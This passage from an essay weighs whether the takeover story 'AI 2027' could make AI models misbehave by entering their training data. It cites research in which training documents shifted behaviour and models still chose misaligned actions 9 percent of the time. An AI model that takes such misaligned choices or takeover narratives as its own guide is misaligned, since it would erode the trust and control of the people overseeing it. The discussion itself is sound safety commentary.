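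This is a reason to take the concern about takeover stories seriously, but it doesn't tell us much about the effect of *AI 2027*. The researchers added large numbers of documents to the training data, whereas *AI 2027* is one story. Even with the articles and arguments it provoked, it is a small addition to decades of science fiction about murderous computers. Asking one group of authors not to publish would barely change the training data. The companies that train the models control that data, and could filter out such stories or add many more about AIs that behave well.

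Kokotajlo advised developers to remove the story if it caused trouble, and still not to trust the AI. His advice not to trust the AI is well supported, since even the models trained on the most encouraging documents chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time.
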